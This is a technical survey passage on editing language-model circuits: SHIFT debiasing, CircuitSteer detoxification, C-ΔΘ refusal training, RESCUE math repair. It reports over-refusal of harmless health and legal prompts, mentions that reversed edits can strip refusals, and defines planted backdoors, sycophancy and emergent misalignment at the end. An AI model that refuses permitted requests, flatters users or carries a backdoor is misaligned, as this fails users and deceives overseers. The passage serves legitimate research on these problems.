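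Features are much easier to interpret than neurons. Machine-learning researchers recruited from an online group rated the interpretability of the 30 most influential units in the biography classifier from 0 to 100. Features averaged 81.5 and neurons 36.0.

### The four steps of SHIFT

Marks and colleagues call their editing method SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). It begins by finding a circuit that explains the classifier's accuracy on the ambiguous set. They score each feature by its indirect effect, which here means

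effect = loss with the feature set to zero − loss of the intact classifier

A positive effect means that the feature helps the classifier predict the label. The classifier reads from 16 SAEs with about 524,000 features between them, too many to test one by one, so a gradient estimate replaces the experiment:

estimated effect = average gradient of the loss × (0 − strength of the feature)

The average is over ten points between the feature's actual strength and zero, much as in EAP-IG. If a feature has strength 2 and an average gradient of −0.3, deleting it should raise the loss by about 0.6. Because the comparison value is zero, the method doesn't need a corrupted prompt for each biography. Marks and colleagues summed each feature's effects over the tokens of each biography, averaged the sums over biographies, and kept the 67 features whose effect was above a threshold.

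These scores cannot separate gender from profession, since features for either lower the loss on the ambiguous set. In the second step, a person therefore judges each feature. The researchers looked at the passages of ordinary text on which each feature was most active, and at the words whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. One feature responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words like "husband" and "née" more likely, so they marked it for deletion. Another responded to "nurse" and "RN", and they kept it. They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant.

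The third step sets those 55 features to zero whenever the classifier runs. The circuit also contains edges between features, but SHIFT does not cut them separately. An optional fourth step retrains the linear classifier on the ambiguous set, with the features still set to zero, to restore any performance lost on the intended task.

### What SHIFT achieved on Pythia-70M

All figures below are percentages on the balanced set. The worst group is the one of the four that the classifier labels least accurately. Gender accuracy should ideally be 50%, the level expected by chance.

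| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The fall in gender accuracy would be weak evidence on its own, because any edit that scrambled the classifier's outputs would also lower it to 50%. Scrambling would even raise accuracy on the worst group from 24.4% towards 50%, but it could not raise it to 76.0%, or raise profession accuracy to 88.5%. Marks and colleagues did not ablate 55 other features as a matched control, though such a control is less necessary here than it was for the toxicity results.

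Retraining also serves as a mild relearning test. It reuses the ambiguous set, so the classifier could return to using gender if that information were still available. Instead, gender accuracy fell slightly, to 52.0%. The test is mild because profession also predicts these labels perfectly, so the classifier could fit them without gender.

The oracle is a classifier trained on the balanced set with correct profession labels, which SHIFT does not use. Retrained SHIFT matches the oracle's profession accuracy and comes within three points of its worst-group accuracy.

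Concept bottleneck probing (CBP) is the only alternative to SHIFT in the table that also doesn't use the balanced set. Marks and colleagues chose 20 task-related keywords, such as "hospital", "patient", "tenure" and "dissertation". They described each biography by its similarity to the model's representation of each keyword, then trained a linear classifier on those 20 numbers. CBP achieves most of SHIFT's improvement without any SAEs, but someone has to list the relevant concepts in advance, whereas SHIFT only requires a person to recognise the irrelevant ones.

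The feature skyline tests the human judgement by using the gender labels of the balanced set to pick the 55 circuit features with the greatest effect on gender predictions. It reaches the same profession accuracy as SHIFT, so people who only looked at the features chose about as well as a procedure with access to the labels. The skyline's worst-group accuracy of 62.9%, which is lower than SHIFT's, looks like an error. With four groups of equal size, no group can be below 68% if the other two figures in that row are correct.

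Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT with neurons but gave up because they could not tell what the neurons meant. The neuron skyline avoids this problem by using the gender labels to pick 55 neurons, and it still does much worse than SHIFT. However, 55 neurons may be too few for a fair test. In the same model's circuits for subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 features and error terms explained most of the performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons explained only half. Ablating a few nodes of a feature circuit was enough to destroy performance on this task, even with every error term intact, but it took hundreds of neurons to have the same effect.

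### What the edit depends on

SHIFT leaves error terms in place because they have no readable meaning for a person to judge. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) repeated the edit with SAEs cut to an eighth of their width, which missed too much. Worst-group accuracy reached only 48.6%, and gender accuracy stayed at 68.2%. Retraining left gender accuracy at 68.8%, which suggests that the cue was still passing through the error term and the classifier continued to use it.

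Muhamed and colleagues' remedy is a specialised SAE. Starting from five biographies, they retrieved 8 million tokens of similar text from the Pile, Pythia's training data, and trained the existing SAEs further on it. With these SAEs, worst-group accuracy rose from 76.0% to 88.5% and profession accuracy from 88.5% to 90.2%. The comparison is probably uneven, because they chose which features to delete using labels from the balanced set, while their figures for the ordinary SAEs are identical to those Marks and colleagues got with human judgement. After the classifier is retrained, the gain on the worst group shrinks to half a percentage point.

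Training the SAEs also takes the most resources. Marks and colleagues used about 2 billion tokens to train each one, for a model that was tiny even by 2024 standards. Developers can now download pretrained SAEs for some larger open models, but for other models they have to train their own.

The human step is harder to assess because the researchers already knew that the spurious cue was gender, whereas SHIFT is meant for cases where nobody knows the cue in advance. Someone who didn't know this might have kept a feature that they deleted. People can also misinterpret features. In the rating study, they often described a feature by topic, such as politics, and overlooked grammatical patterns, such as plural nouns. Deleting a feature may also affect other tasks that use it. For example, the circuits for two kinds of verb agreement shared over 85% of their features. This matters less for a classifier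 that performs only one task.

### Replacing the human judge

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into an automatic benchmark for SAEs. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, takes over the human's job. It sees five passages on which a feature is active and the words the feature promotes, then rates from 0 to 4 how closely the feature relates to each concept. The benchmark scores an SAE by how much of the possible improvement it delivers:

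score = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) ÷ (oracle accuracy − original accuracy)

By this formula, the original SHIFT edit without retraining scores (88.5 − 61.9) ÷ (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

The judge agreed only moderately with human labels. Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect) was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. Because the judge often missed real connections, Karvonen and colleagues kept any feature it rated even slightly relevant to the task.

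The type of SAE mattered more than the number of SAEs. TopK SAEs, a newer design, allow only a fixed number of active features per token. In Pythia-70M, one TopK SAE raised profession accuracy from 59% to 90%, while sixteen SAEs of the older design reached 88%.

The same comparison shows that the gender cue is simple. Deleting features only at the embedding, where the model has not yet combined information across tokens, raised accuracy to 86%. Most of the cue must therefore come from individual words such as "she" and women's names, which a developer who knew about the problem could remove from the biographies. Success on Bias in Bios is weak evidence that deleting features would work on cues that depend on how words combine, which may be harder to find and delete.

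Karvonen and colleagues reversed the test on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, because their classifier already relied mainly on profession. Its accuracy was 86% for profession and 64% for gender, so there was little spurious behaviour to remove. They deleted profession features and measured gender accuracy, which rose to 83% with the best SAE. How strongly the classifier used gender depended on the training settings, and large training batches kept its gender accuracy below 55%. A developer might therefore avoid the spurious cue just by changing these settings, but could not check without balanced data.

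A companion benchmark, Targeted Probe Perturbation, deletes the features tied to one topic and checks that only the classifier for that topic gets worse. Without the language-model judge, a randomly initialised SAE did fairly well on it. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the random SAE having about 9,000 features active at once, more than the 2,304 numbers in the vector it describes. A good score without the judge therefore does not establish that an SAE has found meaningful features.

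### Larger models and simpler probes

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the original profession test on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*. In their runs, the unedited classifiers did rely on gender. They tested their own method, CircuitLasso, and added a baseline called sparse probing, which trains a linear classifier directly on a small number of SAE features, with irrelevant ones set to zero. Each cell gives profession accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

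| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 / 24.4 | 69.6 / 4.1 | 70.8 / 23.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 / 67.7 | 90.1 / 86.8 | 94.7 / 91.5 |
| Sparse probing | 84.0 / 70.0 | 90.5 / 87.5 | 95.0 / 91.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 / 76.0 | 72.8 / 43.7 | 77.1 / 67.9 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 / 89.0 | 94.2 / 92.4 | 96.0 / 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5 / 75.8 | 77.5 / 50.5 | 81.5 / 69.8 |
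| CircuitLasso with retraining | 94.2 / 88.7 | 95.1 / 92.9 | 96.9 / 91.5 |
| Oracle | 93.0 / 91.4 | 95.1 / 91.7 | 95.7 / 90.5 |

Without retraining, SHIFT did badly on both Gemma models. On Gemma-2-2B it reduced gender accuracy to 51.6%, but accuracy on the two groups seen in training also fell, from about 99% to 74%. These figures imply that the edited classifier was right 44% of the time on one of the unseen groups and 99% of the time on the other. The classifier seems to favour one profession now, rather than to have lost all information about profession. Retraining supports that reading, since it raised accuracy to 94.2% with the same features still deleted. Although retraining is an optional fourth step in SHIFT, it is evidently needed on larger models.

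Even with retraining, SHIFT's advantage over sparse probing shrinks as the model grows. Its lead in profession accuracy is 9.1 points on Pythia-70M, 3.7 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.0 on Gemma-2-9B. On the largest model, sparse probing and CBP both do slightly better than retrained SHIFT on the worst group. Larger models may represent professions clearly enough for a simple classifier to find them once someone has restricted its inputs. If so, a developer who can already name the relevant concepts has little reason to look for a circuit.

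### CircuitLasso and edges between features

CircuitLasso makes the search for a feature circuit cheaper. Its basis is the lasso, a form of linear regression with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. Yin and colleagues record the strengths of SAE features on many texts and fit each later feature as

later feature ≈ sum of (coefficient × earlier feature)

Every coefficient that the penalty leaves nonzero becomes an edge. The method needs one forward pass per text, with no ablations and no gradients through the language model. On Gemma-2-9B, the debiasing run took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT, not counting the time a person spends judging features.

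The coefficients also make it possible to ablate a single edge, which could in principle stop gender information from reaching the profession decision while leaving it available elsewhere. Yin and colleagues tested edge ablation on a different task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, using features from GPT-2 small. A small subset of edges accounted for most of the prediction. But they cut the edges in the regression model, not in GPT-2 itself, so the experiment does not show that the same cuts would change GPT-2's behaviour.

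They might not always, because the regression only measures which features occur together, and some of its edges reflect the texts more than the model. One edge runs from a feature for hunger and thirst to a feature for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation, probably due to sentences that contain both, such as "He said that himself was hungry."

To debias the classifier, they ranked the features of a single layer by their coefficients for predicting the profession, deleted the ones related to gender, and passed the rest straight to the classifier. This method does not use edges between features, and they attribute its small gain over SHIFT to working directly on separate features rather than to the circuit.

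### CircuitSteer: pushing along a feature circuit

Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, use feature circuits to change the text a model writes. They work with ready-made SAEs at four or five layers, and connect a feature in one of these layers to a feature in the next if

- both are active on the same prompt,
- their directions point at least slightly the same way (a cosine similarity above 0.10), and
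- the pair occurs more often on prompts that show the unwanted behaviour than on contrasting ones.

Saadatinia and colleagues keep the 30 edges with the largest difference in frequency. At each layer, they average the directions of the connected features. While the model runs, they add λ times this average to the activation, using a negative λ to push away from the behaviour. This is steering rather than ablation, since it applies the same push whether or not the features are active. The method doesn't need a person to judge the features. The edges are based on correlation, and the researchers describe them as approximations to causal influence.

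On RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web, the average Detoxify score fell by 0.113 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.128 in Llama-3.1-8B. Saadatinia and colleagues compared nine methods on two models and four datasets, covering toxicity, anger and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Only CircuitSteer achieved a reduction of at least 0.02 on all eight model-dataset pairs while staying within the study's perplexity limits. It had the largest reduction on three pairs, and ITI, the older head-steering method, had the largest on four.

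Those limits are loose at the lower end. They allow text with 0.01 to 1.5 times the original perplexity, though very low perplexity is often a sign of repetition. In one set of Llama tests, steered text with 0.12 times the original perplexity counted as fluent.

The control experiments also give mixed support for the circuit. With a random projection in place of the SAE, the method still reduced Gemma's toxicity by 0.062, compared with 0.075 for the full method at the same strength. In the three other tests, the random version pushed the text outside the perplexity limits, so the learned features seem to matter there. Dropping the requirement that directions align reduced Gemma's toxicity more than the full method did (0.088), and steering Llama at a single layer reduced sycophancy more than steering at all of them (0.193 against 0.128).

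The method scales to a larger model. On Qwen3.5-27B, with the same thresholds, it reduced toxicity by 0.451 at the strongest setting. Contrastive activation addition, a simpler method that steers the model using the average difference in activations between two sets of prompts, reduced it by 0.417 when applied at several layers.

Saadatinia and colleagues measured the effect on other abilities with λ at −3. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 46% to 43% in Gemma-2-2B and from 67.2% to 64.1% in Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 23.6% to 22.0% in Gemma and from 82.4% to 80.0% in Llama. They consider the MMLU losses to be within sampling noise, but all four scores fell, which makes a small real loss more likely. The GSM8K losses are smaller than those from CausalDetox's head steering, though the two experiments used different models and steering strengths.

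## How does fine-tuning only the circuit work?

Circuit-restricted fine-tuning changes a model's weights once instead of intervening every time the model runs, and it can replace the unwanted behaviour with a better one. For example, training can teach a model to refuse to explain how to plan a burglary, whereas ablating the circuit might stop the explanation but leave the model without a sensible response.

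### From a circuit to a mask over weights

A circuit is a list of nodes and edges, but training changes weights, so the editor first has to decide which weights belong to the circuit. An edge has no weights of its own because it is only one term in the sum that forms a later node's input. In C-ΔΘ, the refusal-training method described earlier, Kasliwal and colleagues therefore score only edges that start at the output of an MLP block and train the weights that produce that output. In Llama-3.1-8B, the last step of each MLP block turns 14,336 internal numbers into the 4,096 numbers, called channels, that the block adds to the residual stream. Editing a channel means training the 14,336 weights that compute it.

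The mask has one entry for every weight in the model, 1 for weights in the circuit and 0 for the rest. Each training step then becomes

new weight = old weight − learning rate × mask × gradient

Suppose two weights start at 0.50 and 0.80, their gradients are 2 and −3, and the learning rate is 0.01. Ordinary training moves them to 0.48 and 0.83. If only the first belongs to the circuit, it still moves to 0.48, but the second is frozen and stays at 0.80. Some training algorithms also shrink every weight slightly at each step, whatever its gradient, so an editor who uses one has to exempt the frozen weights separately. The edited weights replace the old ones in the model file, and the model runs as fast as before.

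Other teams choose different nodes to train. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) adapts Llama models to languages with little training data by training only the attention heads in a circuit and the LayerNorm weights. The MLP blocks stay frozen, and about 2.4% of the parameters can change. Because the LayerNorm weights rescale each layer's input, the edit also affects layers with no selected heads.

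A strict mask limits which weights change, but any output can still change because the trained weights take part in processing every prompt. Training also adjusts those weights in whatever way lowers the loss, which may have little to do with what they did in the original circuit. If a parallel path outside the mask also produces the behaviour, training leaves that path's weights unchanged. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) notes that fine-tuning can make an earlier localisation out of date, so someone making repeated edits may have to locate the circuit again before each one.

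### Training refusals with C-ΔΘ

Kasliwal and colleagues' forget set contains variations on harmless prompts in five categories: crime, hate speech, health, legal opinions and sexual content. The crime version of "Write three adjectives that describe a day" asks for words for plotting a heist, the health version asks for words about feeling unwell today, and the legal version asks for terms that define a court verdict. Few people would call the last two harmful, so refusal rates in the health and legal categories mostly measure how well the model follows a strict rule about topics.

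To find the circuit, Kasliwal and colleagues run the model twice on each harmful prompt. They append a stock refusal in one run, such as "I can't assist with that", and a stock agreement in the other, such as "Sure! Allow me to", each drawn from a list of more than 100 phrases. EAP-IG then estimates how much the model's next-token prediction after the refusal would change if a channel had its value from the agreement run. They average the absolute value of this estimate over all prompts and keep the top 15% or 20% of channels. Because they ignore the sign, the circuit can also include channels that work against refusal.

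For Llama-3.1-8B, the top 20% is 25,395 channels, or about 364 million weights. Most are in layers 1 to 6 and in the final layer.

They then train two copies of the model on the harmful prompts with the same mask. One copy learns to answer with the stock refusals and the other with the stock agreements. The edit adds the difference between the two:

edited weights = original weights + α × (weights of the refusing copy − weights of the agreeing copy)

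Suppose a weight of 0.40 becomes 0.46 in the refusing copy and 0.42 in the agreeing copy. Both copies had to learn to begin with a stock phrase, which might explain the rise of 0.02 that they share. Subtracting the agreeing copy's value from the refusing copy's cancels this shared change and leaves 0.04. With α = 1.5, the edited weight is 0.40 + 1.5 × 0.04 = 0.46.

Neither copy trains on harmless prompts, so the loss doesn't penalize the model for refusing them. The main safeguard is the choice of α. Kasliwal and colleagues try values between 0.1 and 3 and pick the one that makes the model refuse the most harmful prompts while refusing fewer than 10% of harmless ones (15% for the health and legal edits).

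### How selective the refusals are

They edited six models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, one category at a time, for 30 combinations of model and category. Each test used 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The crime edit raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on crime prompts from 42.2% to 83.6%, and its refusal rate on harmless prompts (over-refusal) from 1.2% to 2.6%. Across all 30 combinations, the edited models refused between 14.2% and 92.8% of the harmful prompts, and the health and legal edits were the weakest.

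Averaged over Kasliwal and colleagues' results, over-refusal rose from about 0.9% to 6.5% after the edit. They describe this as only marginally above the original level, but a developer whose users mostly ask harmless questions would probably disagree. Their results include a value of 15.8%, for the legal edit to Gemma-2-9B, although they give the highest as 12.8%. Steering with a single refusal direction was far less selective, with over-refusal between 22.2% and 68.0%.

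The refusals also carried over to differently worded prompts. On WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, the five edits raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate from 32.0% to between 53.4% and 92.4%. The harmless test prompts are plain requests, though, so the study does not measure how often the edited models refuse harmless requests that look suspicious. It also limits every response to 50 tokens, which is enough to detect a refusal at the start but not whether the model then helps anyway.

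The edits had little effect on two of the three tests of other abilities. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, MMLU scores stayed within 1.5 points of the original and GSM8K scores within 2.5. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions such as a word limit, the sexual-content edit lowered Llama's score from 73.9% to 65.4%. The health and legal edits each lowered the original score by 5 points.

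The edits were much less specific to their categories. Kasliwal and colleagues tested them on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests of many kinds. After the crime edit, Llama-3.1-8B refused all of the legal requests, up from 65%, and 90% of the health requests, up from 50%, though the health figure comes from only about ten prompts. This edit would not suit a developer who wants a model to refuse help with crime but still discuss the law.

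They attribute the spread to a shared refusal circuit, because any two of Llama's five masks share about 73% of their channels, compared with the 20% expected by chance. This explanation is plausible, but they used the same lists of stock phrases to find all five masks, which alone would produce some overlap.

They can also merge two edits into one model by averaging the changes to each weight, so a change made by only one edit is halved. Merging the health and sexual-content edits to Gemma-3-4B cut over-refusal from about 6% to 1.6%, which they take as a sign that merging makes the edits more selective. But halving α would probably have had a similar effect, especially as refusals of health prompts also fell, from 53.0% to 39.6%.

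### How much the mask contributes

The most direct test of the mask is to remove it and train all the MLP output weights. On crime prompts, the edited Llama-3.1-8B refused 86.0% of harmful prompts and 15.4% of harmless ones without the mask, compared with 83.6% and 2.6% with it. Kasliwal and colleagues present this as their main evidence that the choice of weights matters, but crime is the favourable case for the mask. The averages below come from their results for all six models, except that the hate-speech row leaves out Gemma-3-12B. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then of harmless ones.

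| Category | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | 81.6 / 9.4 | 82.7 / 5.1 |
| Hate speech | 80.9 / 2.1 | 82.5 / 2.9 |
| Health | 44.3 / 9.1 | 41.4 / 7.3 |
| Legal | 37.6 / 9.1 | 39.1 / 10.4 |
| Sexual content | 60.3 / 5.3 | 65.2 / 6.8 |

The mask gives clearly better results only in the crime category. In the other four categories, the version that refuses more harmful prompts also refuses more harmless ones. Across all the combinations in the table, the models refused 61.5% of harmful prompts and 6.6% of harmless ones with the mask, compared with 60.2% and 7.2% without it.

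The two versions also differ in how they were trained. The masked version changed the weights directly, over 8 passes through 700 examples. The unmasked version used LoRA and made 25 passes through about 4,000. Kasliwal and colleagues attribute the gap to the mask, but their comparison can't separate the mask's effect from the effect of these training differences.

A second baseline used LoRA on every linear weight matrix in Gemma-3-4B's layers and applied the same subtraction. Its main reported results use α = 1.5, where it refused 40.2% of harmless prompts after the health edit. It looks much better at α = 1.0, where it refused 64.8% of harmful and 2.8% of harmless prompts on average over the five categories, compared with 69.0% and 5.6% for the circuit edit. Neither method is clearly better, but the unrestricted baseline is harder to tune because over-refusal rises so steeply between the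 two settings.

Ordinary LoRA training on refusals alone, with no subtraction, did far worse. The trained models refused between 18.6% and 99.2% of harmless prompts, depending on the model and category. This is a weak baseline, since the training uses no harmless examples and has no α to turn down. Together, the baselines suggest that much of C-ΔΘ's selectivity comes from subtracting the agreeing copy and tuning the strength, both of which work without a circuit.

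The cleanest control uses the same training recipe and α but edits the lowest-ranked channels instead of the highest-ranked. These are averages over the five categories, again for harmful and then harmless prompts.

| Channels edited | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 / 1.2 | 22.6 / 0.4 |
| Highest-ranked | 65.0 / 5.6 | 69.0 / 5.6 |
| Lowest-ranked | 44.7 / 1.3 | 65.4 / 8.2 |

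Editing the lowest-ranked channels gave about 20 points less refusal of harmful requests on Llama, but only 3.6 points less on Gemma. Over-refusal on Gemma was higher, though, mostly because of the health edit. The channels that EAP-IG ranked least relevant to refusal could therefore learn most of the refusal behaviour in Gemma.

Even the Llama result is less decisive than it looks. The lowest-ranked edit was weaker on both measures, but it still raised refusal of harmful prompts by 19 points while barely affecting harmless ones. A larger α might have closed the gap, but Kasliwal and colleagues held α fixed. They also did not test randomly chosen channels, which would be the matched control. Other studies, covered later, have found that random locations work as well as discovered ones. Each experiment used one random seed, so small differences in these comparisons may be noise.

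Subtracting the weight changes instead of adding them can remove refusals by pushing the model towards complying with requests. Kasliwal and colleagues therefore plan to release the edited models openly but vet anyone who asks for the masks and the stored weight changes.

### Finding and retraining error circuits with RESCUE

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, treat wrong answers as the unwanted behaviour. They look for an error circuit, a small set of units whose removal corrects a model's mistakes while leaving its right answers alone. They find it by turning units off and testing the effect, rather than by looking for units that are sufficient for the task.

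Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each answer school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The problems a model gets right become its retain set. For those it gets wrong, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, corrects the faulty step and changes as little else as possible. A typical mistake is to treat a 20% discount on a $200 leaf blower as $20 off. The corrected version subtracts $40 and fixes the total.

The units are the rows of the three weight matrices in each MLP block. Llama-3.1-8B has about 1.05 million of these rows. The search has three stages.

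The first trains a mask over these rows while the weights stay frozen. It rewards masks that make both the corrected answers and the original right answers more likely, and it limits how many rows the mask can switch off in each matrix. Liu and colleagues run the model with mask values of only 0 or 1 but use underlying fractional values to compute the gradient, so they don't have to round the mask at the end as Li and colleagues did.

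In the first stage the model only ever reads corrected answers that someone else has written. When it writes its own, an early slip can lead it somewhere the corrected answers never go. The second stage therefore uses reinforcement learning. The masked model writes four answers to each problem, and each answer gets a reward for a correct result and for sound reasoning, as judged by another language model. The training then compares the four:

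advantage = (reward − average reward of the four) ÷ their standard deviation

If two answers earn 1 and two earn 0, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then changes the mask to make the better answers more likely. When all four rewards are equal, the comparison gives no training signal, so training relies more on the corrected answer. Liu and colleagues reject any change to the mask that does too much harm on the retain set.

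The third stage switches rows back on in groups, starting with those the mask suppressed least, and keeps each group on if accuracy holds up. The rows that remain off form the error circuit.

After finding the circuit, Liu and colleagues restore it and train it. They give each selected row an adjustment that starts at zero, then train only these adjustments on the corrected answers, with extra weight on the final answer. They then merge the adjustments into the model.

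### How well RESCUE repaired mistakes

Llama's error circuit contained 1.40% of the rows. On the repair set, which was built around the model's mistakes, switching the circuit off raised accuracy from 6.0% to 69.0%, and retraining it raised accuracy to 75.5%. Qwen's circuit contained 1.49% of the rows. Switching it off raised accuracy from 0% to 50.5%, and retraining it raised accuracy to 53.5%. Ablation alone therefore produced most of the improvement on these problems.

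These figures overstate how well the repair generalises, because three-quarters of each repair set was training data. GSM8K's test problems are a better measure. The table compares the full method with LoRA trained on the same mistakes, and with a version that retrains the circuit from the first stage.

| Model and edit | GSM8K | Average of eight other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 80 | 66.63 |
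| LoRA | 88 | 66.75 |
| First-stage circuit | 87 | 65.00 |
| RESCUE | 91 | 66.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 73 | 62.38 |
| LoRA | 50 | 56.63 |
| First-stage circuit | 73 | 60.00 |
| RESCUE | 77 | 61.25 |

On Qwen, RESCUE beat LoRA by 3 points, and neither method noticeably hurt performance elsewhere. All the benchmark scores are whole percentages, and the reported averages are exactly the averages of those whole numbers. Liu and colleagues may have rounded the scores before averaging, or they may have used 100 questions per benchmark, in which case RESCUE's lead is three questions. They used a single random seed for these comparisons.

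On Llama, circuit fine-tuning beats LoRA by 27 points, but only because LoRA lowered the model's score on the task it was training on from 73% to 50%. A drop that large suggests poor training settings more than an inherent limit of LoRA. The search for the circuit also used problems the model already solved correctly, while LoRA trained only on the corrected mistakes. A LoRA baseline with a retain set would have been a fairer comparison.

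Liu and colleagues report that RESCUE keeps 99.4% of performance on the eight other benchmarks, but this is an average over 20 repairs, many of which fixed a single type of mistake and changed little. The largest loss came from repairing Llama's mistakes on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, which reduced the average of the eight benchmarks from 62.38% to 59.75%.

The repair also had a limit in the medical experiment, where gains on the repair set barely carried over to the public MedMCQA test. Llama's accuracy rose from 0% to 81% on its repair set but stayed at 59% on MedMCQA. Qwen's rose from 3.0% to 78.5% on the repair set and from 59% to 60% on MedMCQA. The models had probably learned the answers to the particular questions in the repair set. Fixing a recurring arithmetic error may help widely because the same error can affect thousands of problems, but learning one drug's side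 effects does little to help a model answer questions about another drug.

### Random rows and reworded problems

To study narrower mistakes, Liu and colleagues picked five recurring errors for each model and used Gemini to write 100 similar problems per error. Switching off between 0.26% and 0.74% of the rows, without retraining, raised accuracy from 0–36% to 76–95%.

For two errors in each model, Liu and colleagues compared the circuit with ten random sets of rows, each with the same number of rows in each weight matrix. They put the random sets through the same mask training and reinforcement learning. Ablating the random sets gave average accuracies between 0.0% and 13.5%, and none got above 30%, whereas the discovered circuits reached 90% to 95%. This is strong evidence that the choice of rows matters for ablation. But they did not retrain the random sets, so we don't know whether training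 random rows would have repaired the models equally well.

The generated problems share a template, so a circuit could depend on the template instead of the reasoning. To test this, Liu and colleagues had Gemini reword every problem without changing the numbers or the solution, then switched off the original circuit. Accuracy rose by an average of 46.2 points in Llama, compared with 74.6 on the original wording, and by 15.0 points in Qwen, compared with 87.2. Rewording therefore removed less than half of the effect in Llama but most of it in Qwen.

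Some of the mistakes depended on how the problems were worded. Before any edit, Qwen solved 2% of one set of problems in their original form and 28% after rewording. Liu and colleagues repeated the whole search on reworded problems in four cases, and the new circuits raised accuracy to between 94% and 96%. An editor who wants a lasting repair should probably include several wordings in the search from the start.

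Repairing the five errors one after another worked fairly well. Average accuracy over the five sets rose from 1.8% to 90.8% in Qwen and from 19.6% to 92.6% in Llama, and no repaired set later lost more than 8 points. However, the repairs lowered Llama's score on MATH-500, a harder mathematics test, from 48% to 42%.

### Giving the circuit more capacity

A less restrictive approach trains every layer but gives more capacity to the layers where the circuit changes most. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) first used EAP-IG to find Pythia-1.4B's circuit before and after fine-tuning it on arithmetic. Relative to their numbers, the edges changed two to three times as fast as the nodes. If this holds more widely, a list of a circuit's nodes should stay accurate for longer during training than a list of its edges.

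They then restarted from the original model and gave LoRA corrections of rank 32 to the five layers with the largest edge changes and rank 8 to the other 19. As a matched control, they gave rank 32 to five random layers instead. The table shows accuracy averaged over five tasks, such as addition and continuing a number sequence, and each result is a mean over five random seeds.

| Method | Parameters trained | Average accuracy |
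|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 91.6% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.88% | 89.2% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 1.75% | 92.2% |
| Higher rank in random layers | 0.72% | 88.6% |
| Higher rank in circuit layers | 0.72% | 92.6% |

Fine-tuning the circuit layers scored 4 points higher than fine-tuning random layers with the same number of trained parameters. About half of that gap comes from the number-sequence task, where accuracy was 92.2% with the circuit layers and 81.7% with random layers. This comparison isolates the effect of choosing where to train, unlike the controls for C-ΔΘ and RESCUE.

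However, Wang and colleagues taught the model arithmetic it was bad at rather than removing a behaviour, and all its layers could still change. Their method also requires fine-tuning the model once to find out where to fine-tune it, which cancels much of the saving. For two-step problems, such as a subtraction followed by a multiplication, they partly avoided this by choosing the layers from the combined circuits of the separate steps. This gave 65.5% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the circuit of the whole task and 62.3% for random layers.

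### CircuitKIT and the choice of circuit

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library that would make such controls easier to run for edits that freeze everything outside the circuit. Its selective fine-tuning tool takes the scores from any of the library's search methods, selects the top few per cent of heads and MLP components, and finds the corresponding positions in the weight matrices. The user can turn these positions into a gradient mask or use them to choose which matrices to train with LoRA. LoRA is the coarser option, because it normally applies to a whole matrix even if the circuit uses only a few of its rows. The library can also train a random selection of the same size with the same recipe, as a control.

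Comparing the circuit with a random selection tests whether the circuit matters, but not whether a different circuit for the same behaviour would have worked equally well. Repeated searches can return different circuits, so the effect of an edit may depend on which one the editor finds. Seth and colleagues, who include all three people who wrote C-ΔΘ, point out that C-ΔΘ was tested with a single discovered circuit and so could not measure this dependence. CircuitKIT has an optional check that repeats the search, applies the edit each time and reports how much the result varies. Seth and colleagues also used only one seed in their own editing experiments, and they leave this measurement to future work.

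## Can sycophancy, emergent misalignment and backdoors be removed this way?

Most circuit discovery scores a component by its effect on a single token, such as "are" rather than "is". That works less well for the behaviours in this section, because recognising them can take a whole answer and depends heavily on context. Sycophancy here means agreeing with users even when they are wrong, so "You're right, I apologise" is sycophantic only if the user is wrong. Emergent misalignment is misbehaviour on many subjects after fine-tuning on harmful examples from only one, such as bad medical advice. A backdoor is a response that an attacker plants during training to appear only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger.

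Researchers have tried circuit edits on sycophancy, emergent misalignment and backdoors in open-weight models. In the emergent misalignment and backdoor experiments, researchers had deliberately introduced the unwanted behaviour.

### Twenty neurons behind giving way

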